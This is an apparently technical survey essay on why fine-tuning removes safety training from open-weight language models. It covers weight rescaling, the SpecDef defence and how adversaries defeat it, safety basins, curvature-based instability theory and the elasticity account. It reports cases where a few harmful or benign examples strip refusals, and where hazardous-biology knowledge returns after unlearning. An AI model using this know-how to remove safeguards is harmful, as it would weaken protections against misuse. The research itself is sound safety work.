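Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) connect reparameterization directly to recovery time in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They ask whether removing harmful information from a model guarantees that fine-tuning will be slow to restore it. They measure this information using mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one quantity from another and is zero when the two are independent.

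Their central proposition describes what gradient descent does after a reparameterization. Let $A$ be an invertible matrix such that replacing the weights $\theta$ with $A\theta$ never changes the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Start gradient descent from $A\theta_0$ and, after each step, translate the result back into the original weights by applying $A^{-1}$. The translated weights follow

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,A^{-1}A^{-\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

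Rescaling a model therefore has the same effect as giving different directions in weight space different learning rates. The lopsided model trains exactly as the balanced model would if the learning rate for $b$ were 200 times higher and the learning rate for $a$ were 200 times lower. This equivalence holds at every step, but only for plain gradient descent. If fine-tuning freezes the rescaled weights, as some methods do, the rescaling may have no effect.

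So a quantity that doesn't change under rescaling can't by itself guarantee a long recovery time. Any such guarantee must hold for every rescaled version of the model, including the one that recovers fastest. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues make this argument about mutual information, but it applies equally to the KL divergence from the base model. For example, a divergence of 5 nats can't guarantee that recovery will take a thousand steps if a rescaled model with the same outputs recovers in ten.

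An even simpler example shows that a model can recover in one gradient step even when its outputs contain no information about the answer. Let the input $X$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the correct answer be $X$, and let the model output $aX$. At $a=0$ the model outputs zero for every input, so its output has no mutual information with the answer. The squared-error loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, whose gradient at zero is −1. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model is then always right. If the model outputs $abX$ instead, the weights $(a,b)=(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ both give zero for every input, but gradient descent recovers from $(0,1)$ in one step and can never leave $(0,0)$, where the gradient is zero. The task is easy to learn in this example because the input already contains the answer, and a pretrained network's features may make a suppressed task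 nearly as easy.

The largest experiment used two language models with 6.9 billion weights. One model's developers had filtered text about biological hazards out of its pretraining data, while the other was pretrained on the unfiltered data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rescaled matching parts of each model so that the changes cancelled, then fine-tuned all the weights on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology for 293 updates of plain gradient descent. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives medians.

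| Model | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to slow training | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to speed up training | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling the filtered model closed the gap on the training questions, and rescaling the unfiltered model made it slower than the filtered one. Part of the advantage that the Singapore Consensus reported for filtering may therefore depend on how a model's weights are scaled. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues call the filtered model's resistance an artefact of its parameterization, but their results don't establish this. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the original unfiltered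 model, although that difference is uncertain with 100 test questions and three runs. They also rescaled the unfiltered model only to slow it down. A fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model at its best learning rate, and the unfiltered model might then keep its lead.

A smaller experiment used BERT-Tiny, a two-layer text model, on a news-sorting task. The model distinguished two categories of news with 91.7% accuracy before an unlearning procedure and 53.4% after it, where guessing would give 50%. It needed an average of 252 fine-tuning steps to recover. In one run, rescaling the weights without changing the outputs cut the recovery time from 280 steps to 25. Both figures are the best results from three learning rates, and both came from the highest rate. Without the rescaling, the model might therefore have recovered in fewer than 280 steps at an even higher learning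 rate.

In another test in the same paper, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues attached a small classifier to a frozen language model and prepared versions with identical outputs but different internal scales. Recovery took a median of one step at the largest scale and 306 steps at one fiftieth of that scale. But a suitably higher learning rate would have restored the original speed exactly, so the slow versions were no harder to retrain for anyone willing to tune it.

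### Slowing fine-tuning without changing the outputs

A defender can use the same freedom to make a model hard to fine-tune while leaving its outputs unchanged. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called SpecDef that does this by greatly enlarging the effect of a few weight matrices along certain directions and adding weights that cancel the enlargement. The paper's Theorem 6 states that such a change can raise the largest curvature of the fine-tuning loss above any chosen level without altering the function the model computes.

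High curvature sped up training in the two-weight model, but here it is high enough to slow training. Ordinary steps overshoot and wreck the model, and steps small enough to be safe are too small to have any effect in the computer's limited-precision arithmetic. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a mild version of their defence can speed up training, and they intend the defence only for extreme settings.

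Their choice of curvature also bears on whether distance explains fragility. For a well-behaved loss, the standard guarantee for the best gradient method is that the required number of steps grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{L}\;\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|,$$

where $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature and $\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|$ is the distance from the starting weights to the target. Moving the aligned weights further away should therefore also slow recovery. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues reject this option because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and because earlier attempts to increase the distance had not worked. Their theorem shows that the other factor can be made as large as desired without any change in the outputs.

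The experiments support the claim for ordinary fine-tuning. At multipliers from a thousand to a billion, scores on five benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. The main test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning for hazardous biology. Without the defence, the model relearned enough to score above 60% on a test of that knowledge within 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run at every learning rate tested damaged the model's general language ability before it could relearn the material. None of the ten earlier defences in the comparison withstood fine-tuning once the learning rate varied. However, the new defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is a serious drawback.

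The defence also fails against an opponent who understands it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that such an opponent can undo it with overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, this took roughly four to ten times as many weights, depending on the strength of the defence. In the slowest case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. They conclude that such methods can protect against accidental loss of safeguards but not against a capable adversary. Under their assumptions, the same limit applies to every defence that relies only on slowing convergence.

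### Whether ordinary training produces such weights

A defender of the original explanation could reply that all these weights are artificial. No developer's safety training ends at (20, 0.1), and the explanation may still hold for the models developers release even if it fails for contrived weights.

This reply has good theoretical support. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that, for a broad class of networks, gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes the difference between the squared sizes of different layers. In the two-weight model, this means that $a^2-b^2$ stays constant. Training that starts from the small weights (0.1, 0.05) and raises the refusal rate to 88% ends at about (1.416, 1.413), almost exactly balanced. To end at (20, 0.1), training would have to start from extremely lopsided weights. *Deep linear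 networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) also supports the reply. Rescaling can make the curvature of these networks arbitrarily high, but training tends to find solutions where it is low.

The reply is strongest when comparing an aligned model with its own base model. Plain gradient steps don't move along exactly flat directions, so safety training tends not to rescale the base model's weights. If the base model is balanced, the aligned model probably is too.

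However, real training doesn't keep these scales fixed. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer by a positive constant doesn't change the network's output, but it changes how fast those weights learn. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that under plain gradient descent the effective learning rate falls with the square of the weights' size, so doubling the weights cuts it to a quarter. The paper also notes that weights typically grow during training unless something restrains them.

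Training can also produce weights that learn slowly without any deliberate construction. Lyle and colleagues trained a small image classifier on random labels, replaced the labels with new random ones, and repeated this 500 times. In the version with normalization layers, the weights grew and the network became worse at learning each new set of labels. When they shrank the weights back to their original size after every round, which didn't change the outputs, the network kept learning as well as a new one. The task is artificial and much longer than any safety training, but the mechanism is the same as in the constructed examples.

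Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, can move a network in the opposite direction. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports that weight decay shrank the final layer, whose scale affects the output, much less than the layers whose scale doesn't. Smaller weights in those other layers make the network learn faster at the same learning rate. In the two-weight model, by contrast, weight decay would gradually even out the weights. Ordinary training can therefore make a model faster or slower to fine-tune, depending on the architecture and settings.

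Evidence from language models is more relevant but harder to interpret. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models with similar pretraining losses could differ in how well they adapted. For one model with a billion weights, a decay setting of 0.6 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 1.0 gave the best reasoning results after fine-tuning. However, similar losses don't imply identical outputs, and Han and colleagues measured final performance, not the number of fine-tuning steps needed to reach it. Weight decay also changed the models' representations, so differences in scale may not account for the result.

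Ordinary training therefore seems unlikely to make one model fine-tune a hundred times faster than another with the same outputs, but smaller differences are plausible. The constructed weights matter more once a developer releases a model, because anyone who downloads it can rescale it before fine-tuning. Anyone predicting how long its safeguards will last therefore has to consider the many other sets of weights that give the same outputs, as well as the released ones.

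## How curvature can carry fine-tuning into unsafe weights

Safety training may be easy to remove because of the shape of weight space around the aligned model, rather than because the base model is close by. On this view, most small weight changes leave refusals intact, but a few kinds destroy them, and fine-tuning tends to make those changes. An aligned model could then be fragile even if safety training had moved it far from the base model.

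### The safety basin

Early evidence came from adding random noise to the weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved four open chat models in small steps along random directions in weight space, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer. They gave every altered version 80 harmful requests. Near the original weights, the altered models complied about as rarely as the originals. Peng and colleagues call this region a "safety basin". Further out, compliance jumped almost at once to a high level. General ability, by contrast, declined gradually from the start.

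Fine-tuning easily moved models out of the basin. Ten harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance with 520 requests from 0.2% to 85.2%, and raised that of another chat model, Vicuna-7B, from 2.5% to 89.2%. The amount of training alone didn't determine the result, since compliance stayed at about 0.2% when Peng and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones and trained Llama for twice as many passes. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so nonsense could count as a harmful answer, although they report that the altered models still wrote fluently.

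So a model can tolerate large random changes to its weights and still lose its refusals after a handful of gradient steps.

### Why random changes should do little harm

Springer and colleagues explain the tolerance with a short calculation. Their measure of safety loss, the KL divergence on safety prompts, is about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$ for a small weight change $\Delta$, with the Fisher matrix $F$ averaged over those prompts. Suppose that $\Delta$ has length $\eta$ and points in a completely random direction among $n$ weights. No direction is favoured, so each one receives on average $1/n$ of the squared length, and the expected loss is

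$$\mathbb{E}[\text{safety loss}]\approx\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F).$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Suppose a model with 7 billion weights has 100 directions of curvature 1 that affect safety, and the rest are flat. A random weight change of length 1 then shifts the output distribution by about 0.000000007 nats. A change of the same length entirely within the 100 sensitive directions shifts it by 0.5 nats, which is 70 million times as much.

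Harmless fine-tuning would therefore be safe if it moved the weights at random, but gradient descent moves them in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss on the training data. The calculation also treats $F$ as fixed, although the sensitive directions can change as the weights change.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Training on harmful requests paired with harmful answers produces a gradient that already points partly into the sensitive directions. The weights therefore move in those directions in proportion to training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Safety loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with the square of training time.

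It is harder to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can remove safety training. Springer and colleagues propose that the gradient from such data starts out nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then turns towards them. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights, $\nabla g$ the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and $P$ the projection onto the $d$ directions in which $F$ has the highest curvature. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts.

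1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Each of the $d$ directions has curvature of at least $\lambda$, and the curvatures in all other directions add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so that $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The change in the gradient along the path does have such a component, so that $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\|\ge\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

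The matrix $F$ is a curvature that describes how much the model's replies to safety prompts change when its weights change, while $\nabla g$ describes the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Coupling means that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes the weights in directions where $F$ is high.

In the limit of very small steps, the weights $\theta(t)$ follow the gradient downhill from the aligned weights $\theta_0$, and a Taylor expansion gives

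$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g+O(t^3).$$

The term in $t$ moves the weights very little in the sensitive directions because of initial orthogonality, but the term in $t^2$ does move them there because of curvature coupling. Movement in those directions therefore grows like $t^2$. Safety loss depends on the square of this movement, so it should grow like $t^4$, which is called the fourth-power law.

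A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let $u$ improve the model's mathematics and let $s$ lower its refusals, with the aligned model at $u=s=0$. Suppose the loss on a set of mathematics problems is

$$L=-u-k\,u\,s.$$

At first, the gradient points only along $u$. Once $u$ has grown, lowering refusals also reduces the loss, perhaps because both skills now draw on a general habit of answering whatever the user asks. Since $u$ grows like $t$, $s$ grows like $kt^2/2$. If the curvature along $s$ is $\lambda$, the safety loss is then about $\lambda k^2t^4/8$.

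With $\lambda=k=1$, the loss is 0.0000125 nats at $t=0.1$ and 0.0002 nats at $t=0.2$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Data that push on $s$ directly, with a gradient of 1, would cause a loss of 0.005 nats at $t=0.1$ and 0.02 nats at $t=0.2$. Doubling the time multiplies this loss by only four, but at $t=0.2$ it is still 100 times the loss from harmless data. The law predicts that harmless data do very little damage at first and that the damage then grows quickly. Springer and colleagues suggest that this is why safety failures can look sudden.

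### A gap in the fourth-power law

The derivation of the drift is sound, but the step from drift to safety loss is not. The quadratic approximation of the loss has an error of order $\|\Delta\|^3$. The model moves a distance proportional to $t$, mostly in directions that don't affect safety, so the error could be of order $t^3$. For small $t$ that is larger than $t^4$, so the published lower bound is negative.

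The gap matters because the law can fail. Suppose refusals in the two-weight model depend on $s+qu^2$ instead of on $s$ alone. The extra term doesn't affect the curvature at the starting point, so all three parts of the condition still hold. But after time $t$ the quantity that controls refusals has changed by about $(k/2+q)\,t^2$, which is zero if $q=-k/2$. In that case the model drifts along $s$ as predicted, but its movement along $u$ cancels the effect on refusals. Conversely, if $k=0$ and $q$ is not zero, safety loss still grows with the fourth power of time even though there is no coupling.

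An appendix to the paper partly addresses this by allowing the sensitive directions to rotate as the weights change. The resulting correction is of the same order as the drift, and the fourth-power law holds only if the coupling is stronger than the rotation. This substantial extra condition undercuts the paper's claim that degradation is "structurally inevitable". A safer conclusion is that a perpendicular first gradient doesn't guarantee safety, because effects of order $t^2$ can still change the refusals.

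The law also holds only for a limited period of training. If the gradient initially has even a slight component in the sensitive directions, that component dominates early on and the loss grows like $t^2$. If training continues for long, terms that the expansion omits dominate instead.

### What Springer and colleagues measured

Springer and colleagues tested whether sensitivity is low-rank, meaning concentrated in a few directions, and how much the finished weight changes overlap with those directions. For the first test, they collected gradients on 100 safe replies, one weight matrix at a time, and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. They used these to estimate $F$ and found that a few directions had far higher curvature than the rest. A matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 directions with any curvature, so some of this concentration was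 guaranteed, and the informative part is how steeply the curvature falls within those 100.

They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. An automatic judge rated the models' replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
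| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random everyday instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 everyday instructions selected to break safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

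For each fine-tuned model, they computed an Overlap Score, $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$ with the compressed weight change in place of $\Delta$. Apart from a factor of one half, this is the local formula for safety loss. When they trained all the weights, the score was high for the openly harmful data and the two sets of bad advice, and clearly lower for the summaries, random instructions and mathematics.

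That is modest support for the theory, since anyone who read the datasets could have sorted them the same way. The selected everyday instructions look harmless but raised both models' ratings to about 3.7, and their Overlap Score did not stand out from those of the benign datasets. The mathematics result also fits the theory poorly, because mathematics raised Qwen's rating to 3.42 despite a low score. A developer can compute the score without running any safety tests, but only after fine-tuning, because it depends on the finished weight change.

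Under LoRA, the score no longer tracked harm clearly. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, so curvature measured before fine-tuning predicts harm poorly. They also suggest that coupling matters more under LoRA. Neither suggestion has been tested. The LoRA results also contradict their statement that all fine-tuning increases harmfulness, since Llama's harmfulness rating was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after training on summaries or mathematics.

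Most importantly, Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling term $\nabla g\,g$, which they consider too computationally demanding. They also did not check whether the first gradient was nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, or track how safety loss grew over time. The experiments therefore do not test the parts of the theory that distinguish it from a simpler account, in which harmful weight changes overlap with sensitive directions from the start.

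The measurement may take less compute than they suggest, because finding the product of $\nabla g$ with $g$ doesn't require the whole matrix $\nabla g$. Taking a tiny step along the gradient, computing the gradient again and dividing the change in the gradient by the step size gives a good estimate, using roughly the compute of two gradient calculations. Projecting the result onto a few dozen estimated sensitive directions would add little more.

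### Curvature before and after harmless fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues measured how curvature changes during training in their Llama-3.1-8B experiments, where training on 100 everyday instructions removed most refusals. They estimated the Fisher matrix block by block from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and again from 100 science questions paired with correct answers. Both estimates used the same number of examples, so comparing them is more informative than looking at either spectrum alone. The steepest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for science. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%.

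Safety training then cut the model's highest curvature with respect to refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on the everyday instructions, this curvature fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's output matrix. In a separate model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the corresponding curvature for science only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output that normally turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

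The paper compared curvature before and after fine-tuning, so the sharpening may be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. Its curvature estimate squares the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal, and that gradient shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely. In the earlier one-weight model of refusal, the squared gradient falls by a factor of about 55 when the refusal rate rises from 12% to 88%. This effect may account for most of the measured flattening, especially as the 100 requests came from the aligned model's own training set. It would also raise the estimate once fine-tuning made refusals less likely, but it doesn't explain why the increase was confined to the last layers.

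Guo and colleagues also copied internal activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one while both read the same harmful request. Copying the final layer's output restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing, but this figure was bound to be high because almost nothing happens between that layer and the choice of the next token. Copying from earlier layers was more informative. It restored much less, which places a good part of the damage late in the network. Starting each reply with "I'm sorry", without changing the weights, cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one fine-tuned model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

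Their test of data selection bears most directly on Springer and colleagues' theory. Guo and colleagues ranked everyday instructions by how similar their gradients were to the gradient of openly harmful data, then trained on the 100 least similar. Compliance still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for a random 100. A second ranking method gave 62% to 71%. So the direction of the first gradient matters, but avoiding the harmful direction at the start doesn't keep the model safe. Curvature coupling would produce this pattern, but so would a first gradient that still overlaps somewhat with the sensitive directions. Guo and colleagues did not measure that overlap.

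They also tried ASAM, a training method that favours flat regions of the fine-tuning loss. With 100 examples, it lowered compliance from 64–72% to 19–33% in the three Qwen models, but by only 8 to 18 percentage points in the three Llama models. These reductions fit a curvature-based explanation, but ASAM flattens the loss on the new task, not on safety prompts, and it may protect refusals in some other way.

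### Spillover without curvature

Harmless data can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere even if the path does not bend. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues use "fine-tuning spillover" to mean any change in a model's outputs on inputs that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect. They prove a lower bound on this spillover for models trained with squared error.

The argument is simplest when the outputs depend linearly on the weights. Suppose fine-tuning has to change the outputs on a few examples by a total of $\|r\|$. If a weight change of length 1 can alter those outputs by at most $\sigma$, the weights must move by at least $\|r\|/\sigma$. Gradient descent moves them only within the space spanned by the examples' own gradients. Now suppose that every movement of length 1 within this space changes the outputs on the other inputs by at least $\omega$, as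 a root mean square. Then

$$\text{spillover}\;\ge\;\frac12\left(\frac{\omega\,\|r\|}{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

where spillover is half the average squared change in the other outputs. The number $\omega$ measures how far the directions needed for the new task overlap with those that control behaviour elsewhere. For models that are not linear, Awasthi and colleagues prove a similar bound with a smaller constant, provided that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way.

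The bound is relevant to the claim that closeness explains fragility, because a small weight change doesn't prevent spillover. If $\sigma$ is large, the model can learn the new task with a tiny weight change, and if $\omega$ is also large, that change still alters its behaviour on other inputs. In one experiment, Awasthi and colleagues fine-tuned a small attention network on 100 examples with a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. The penalty substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large whenever the two kinds of input shared many directions.

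The guarantee weakens as the training set grows, because the worst case determines $\omega$. If the gradients of 1,000 examples span even one direction that doesn't affect harmful prompts, $\omega$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea only on small synthetic problems and say that language models need a separate study. Spillover changes the replies to harmful prompts, but that change could just as well make refusals firmer.

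Spillover and the Alignment Instability Condition are competing explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless data can damage safety. Spillover requires the first gradient to overlap with directions that matter for safety, while the condition requires no such overlap. Measuring the overlap in a real language model at the first step of harmless fine-tuning would help decide between them.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

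Both accounts would be easier to act on if the sensitive directions affected only safety. A developer could then find them and block movement along them, while still letting fine-tuning change the weights in other directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none.

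They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and extracted the directions in which each weight matrix had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics, harmful answers, or a mixture with 20% harmful examples. They kept only the part of each fine-tuning weight change that lay along the main alignment directions and compared the result with keeping the part along an equal number of random directions.

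Keeping the alignment directions preserved more of the mathematical gain than keeping random ones, but also more of the harm, so their effect was not specific to safety. In the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the mixture, keeping the leading half of the alignment directions gave 55% accuracy in mathematics and a harm rating of 1.80. Keeping random halves gave 52% to 53% accuracy and harm ratings of 1.63 to 1.68. Removing the alignment directions instead lowered both harm and mathematical accuracy, with no clear gain in safety for a given loss of mathematical accuracy.

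Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the weight changes made by different kinds of training. The strongest overlap was between training on mathematics and training on harmful answers. If safety had a region of its own, the strongest overlap should have been between alignment and harmful fine-tuning, because harmful fine-tuning destroys what alignment builds.

The 7-billion-weight Qwen model fits their conclusion less well. The leading half of the directions accounted for about 45% of the increase in harm, compared with roughly 25% for random halves. But it accounted for only 14% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 14% and 29% for the two kinds of random half. The differences are about 0.1 to 0.2 points on a five-point scale, so they may be noise.

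A larger limitation is that these experiments don't test the directions that Springer and colleagues define. Ponkshe and colleagues looked at the directions in which training had moved the weights most, whereas the Fisher matrix identifies the directions in which a small movement changes the outputs most. The two can differ greatly. Zhu and colleagues' evidence suggests that reinforcement learning moves weights mainly in directions of low curvature, so the largest changes may be among the least important for behaviour. The concentrated Fisher spectra don't settle the dispute either, because they show that safety depends heavily on a few directions but not whether other abilities depend on the same ones.

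The Alignment Instability Condition requires only that safety be sensitive to a small set of directions, which other skills may also use. But if safety shares its directions with general ability, a gradient from harmless data is less likely to start out perpendicular to them. Ponkshe and colleagues' results therefore make a perpendicular start less plausible and ordinary spillover more plausible. They also suggest that blocking the shared directions would reduce the model's ability to learn.

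### Direction as well as distance

The explanation from closeness assumes that models with close weights are only a few training steps apart, and that harmful fine-tuning heads towards the unaligned model nearby. Direction complicates both assumptions, because a distance that is safe in one direction can be many times too far in another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, measured how far they could move three aligned models before safety broke down, first along the line through the base and aligned models, then along the direction taken by harmful fine-tuning. For Llama-2-7B, the limits were 0.1287 and 0.0099 on a relative scale, a 13-fold difference. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2-7B and 67 for Gemma-2-9B. Each limit is the distance to the furthest safe point, whichever side of the aligned model it is on, so the larger limits may not apply to movement back towards the base model.

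Harmful fine-tuning also did not reverse the weight changes made by safety training. If it had, the cosine similarity between its direction and the direction from the base model to the aligned model would have been close to −1. Yang and colleagues found an average of 0.0006 for Llama-2-7B, whether they trained on 10 harmful examples or 500. This is far from −1, although the exact value is hard to interpret because they report 0.0085 for random directions, when about 0.00001 would be typical for 7 billion weights.

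A cosine near zero is still compatible with a weaker version of the claim. Suppose safety training moved the weights by 10 units, of which only 0.1 lay in a direction that affects refusals. Fine-tuning that undid only this 0.1 would restore the base model's compliance, and its cosine similarity with the original change would be −0.01. Fine-tuning would then need to cover only a hundredth of the distance to the base model, and moving the aligned model further away in the other directions would not protect it.

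## The data compression account of why models revert

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further fine-tuning tends to return aligned models to the base model's output distribution because pretraining uses far more data than alignment. They call this tendency elasticity, by analogy with a stretched spring. They first released the work in 2024, and it won a Best Paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

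### Models as compressors

A model that predicts text can also compress it. If the model gives a reply probability $p$, an efficient code needs about $-\ln p$ nats to store that reply, so likely replies get short codes. Ji and colleagues picture a dataset as a tree in which each branch adds a token. They cut the tree off at a fixed depth, which leaves $M$ possible segments of text. Their normalized compression rate for a dataset $\mathcal{D}_j$ is the average code length of its segments, minus the length needed if all $M$ were equally likely:

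$$\gamma_j=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_j}\big[-\ln p_\theta(x)\big]-\ln M.$$

A lower value means better compression. The average code length is the dataset's entropy, which training can't change, plus the KL divergence of the dataset from the model. If $\gamma_j$ falls by 0.1, the model's outputs have moved 0.1 nats closer to that dataset. This account also concerns output closeness, but to the training data, and it averages over replies in that data, while the usual penalty averages over the model's own replies.

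### The elasticity theorem

The theorem involves three datasets: the pretraining data $\mathcal{D}_1$, the much smaller alignment data $\mathcal{D}_2$, and a small amount of later fine-tuning data $\mathcal{D}_3$. Let $k=|\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$ and $l=|\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$. When $k$ is very large and $l$ very small, the theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\Big(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\Big),\qquad \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}<0,\qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}>0,$$

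where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". In words, a little fine-tuning makes the model slightly better at compressing the pretraining data and much worse at compressing the alignment data. If the pretraining data are a million times larger, the second change is about a million times faster.

The proof makes three main assumptions. The first is that the trained model's distribution is the average of the three datasets' distributions, weighted by dataset size. The second is that the datasets are statistically independent. The third is that the probabilities of each dataset's segments follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, in which a few segments are far more common than the rest. Ji and colleagues regard the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

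The factor $k$ doesn't actually depend on it. Before fine-tuning, the model is by assumption the weighted average of $\mathcal{D}_1$ and $\mathcal{D}_2$, and no other distribution compresses the two together as well. At an optimum, a small change has no first-order effect on the total code length, so

$$k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}+\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=0.$$

If the model encodes the pretraining data in fewer bits, it must encode the alignment data in more. Since there are $k$ times fewer alignment examples, the increase per alignment example is $k$ times the decrease per pretraining example. This is the intuition for why the model should lose its fit to a small alignment dataset first.

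### Problems with the proof

The argument above determines the ratio of the two changes but not their signs, and the published signs are wrong under the theorem's assumptions. Suppose $k=100$, and each dataset independently gives every segment either half or one and a half times the average probability. Adding a third dataset one hundredth the size of the alignment data then shortens the average alignment code by about 0.00003 nats and lengthens the average pretraining code by a hundredth as much. Pareto distributions give the same signs. The alignment code gets shorter because a model dominated by pretraining data gives some alignment segments too little probability, and unrelated data spread the probability more evenly. The proof misses this effect because it drops a term as large as the difference it calculates.

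The published signs do hold if the fine-tuning data resemble the pretraining data, and harmful answers may well resemble what the base model would have written. But then the content of the new data explains why fine-tuning moves the model back towards the base model, and the size of the pretraining set isn't needed to explain the direction.

The more serious problem is that averaging by size ignores the order of training. Suppose the pretraining data refuse a certain kind of request 12% of the time, and outnumber the alignment data on such requests by 1,000 to one. Even if the alignment data always refuse, the averaged model would refuse only 12.1% of the time, so safety training would hardly work. Harmful fine-tuning would do very little either. If its answers never occur in the alignment data, the average alignment code grows by

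$$\ln\Big(1+\frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_1|+|\mathcal{D}_2|}\Big),$$

which is negligible for a hundred examples after trillions of tokens of pretraining. It also gets smaller as either the pretraining set or the alignment set grows. Real models evidently give recent training far more weight than this. The theorem compares how much one model loses on two datasets, and it gives no reason to expect a model with more pretraining or more safety training to lose its refusals sooner than another model.

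### Resistance

Ji and colleagues use "resistance" for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. To test for it, they checked whether training a model back to an earlier stage is easier than training it forward. They saved three successive snapshots each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning on instruction following, truthfulness or safety. They then trained earlier snapshots on replies written by later ones, and later snapshots on replies written by earlier ones, using the same prompts and settings. Finally, they measured the cross-entropy between each newly trained model and its target snapshot, with lower values meaning a closer match.

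Going back gave the lower figure in all 27 comparisons, but the gaps on safety data were often small:

| Model, safety data | Back from 2 to 1 | Forward from 1 to 2 | Back from 3 to 1 | Forward from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2730 | 0.2809 | 0.2845 | 0.2883 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.2419 | 0.2439 | 0.2464 | 0.2606 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.2097 | 0.2156 | 0.2277 | 0.2709 |

Cross-entropy includes the target's own entropy, so all else equal, it is lower when the target snapshot's replies are more predictable. An appendix reduces this problem by using KL divergence instead. Between the first two snapshots of Llama-2-7B, the KL divergence was 0.28 going back to the earlier snapshot and 0.46 going forward to the later one.

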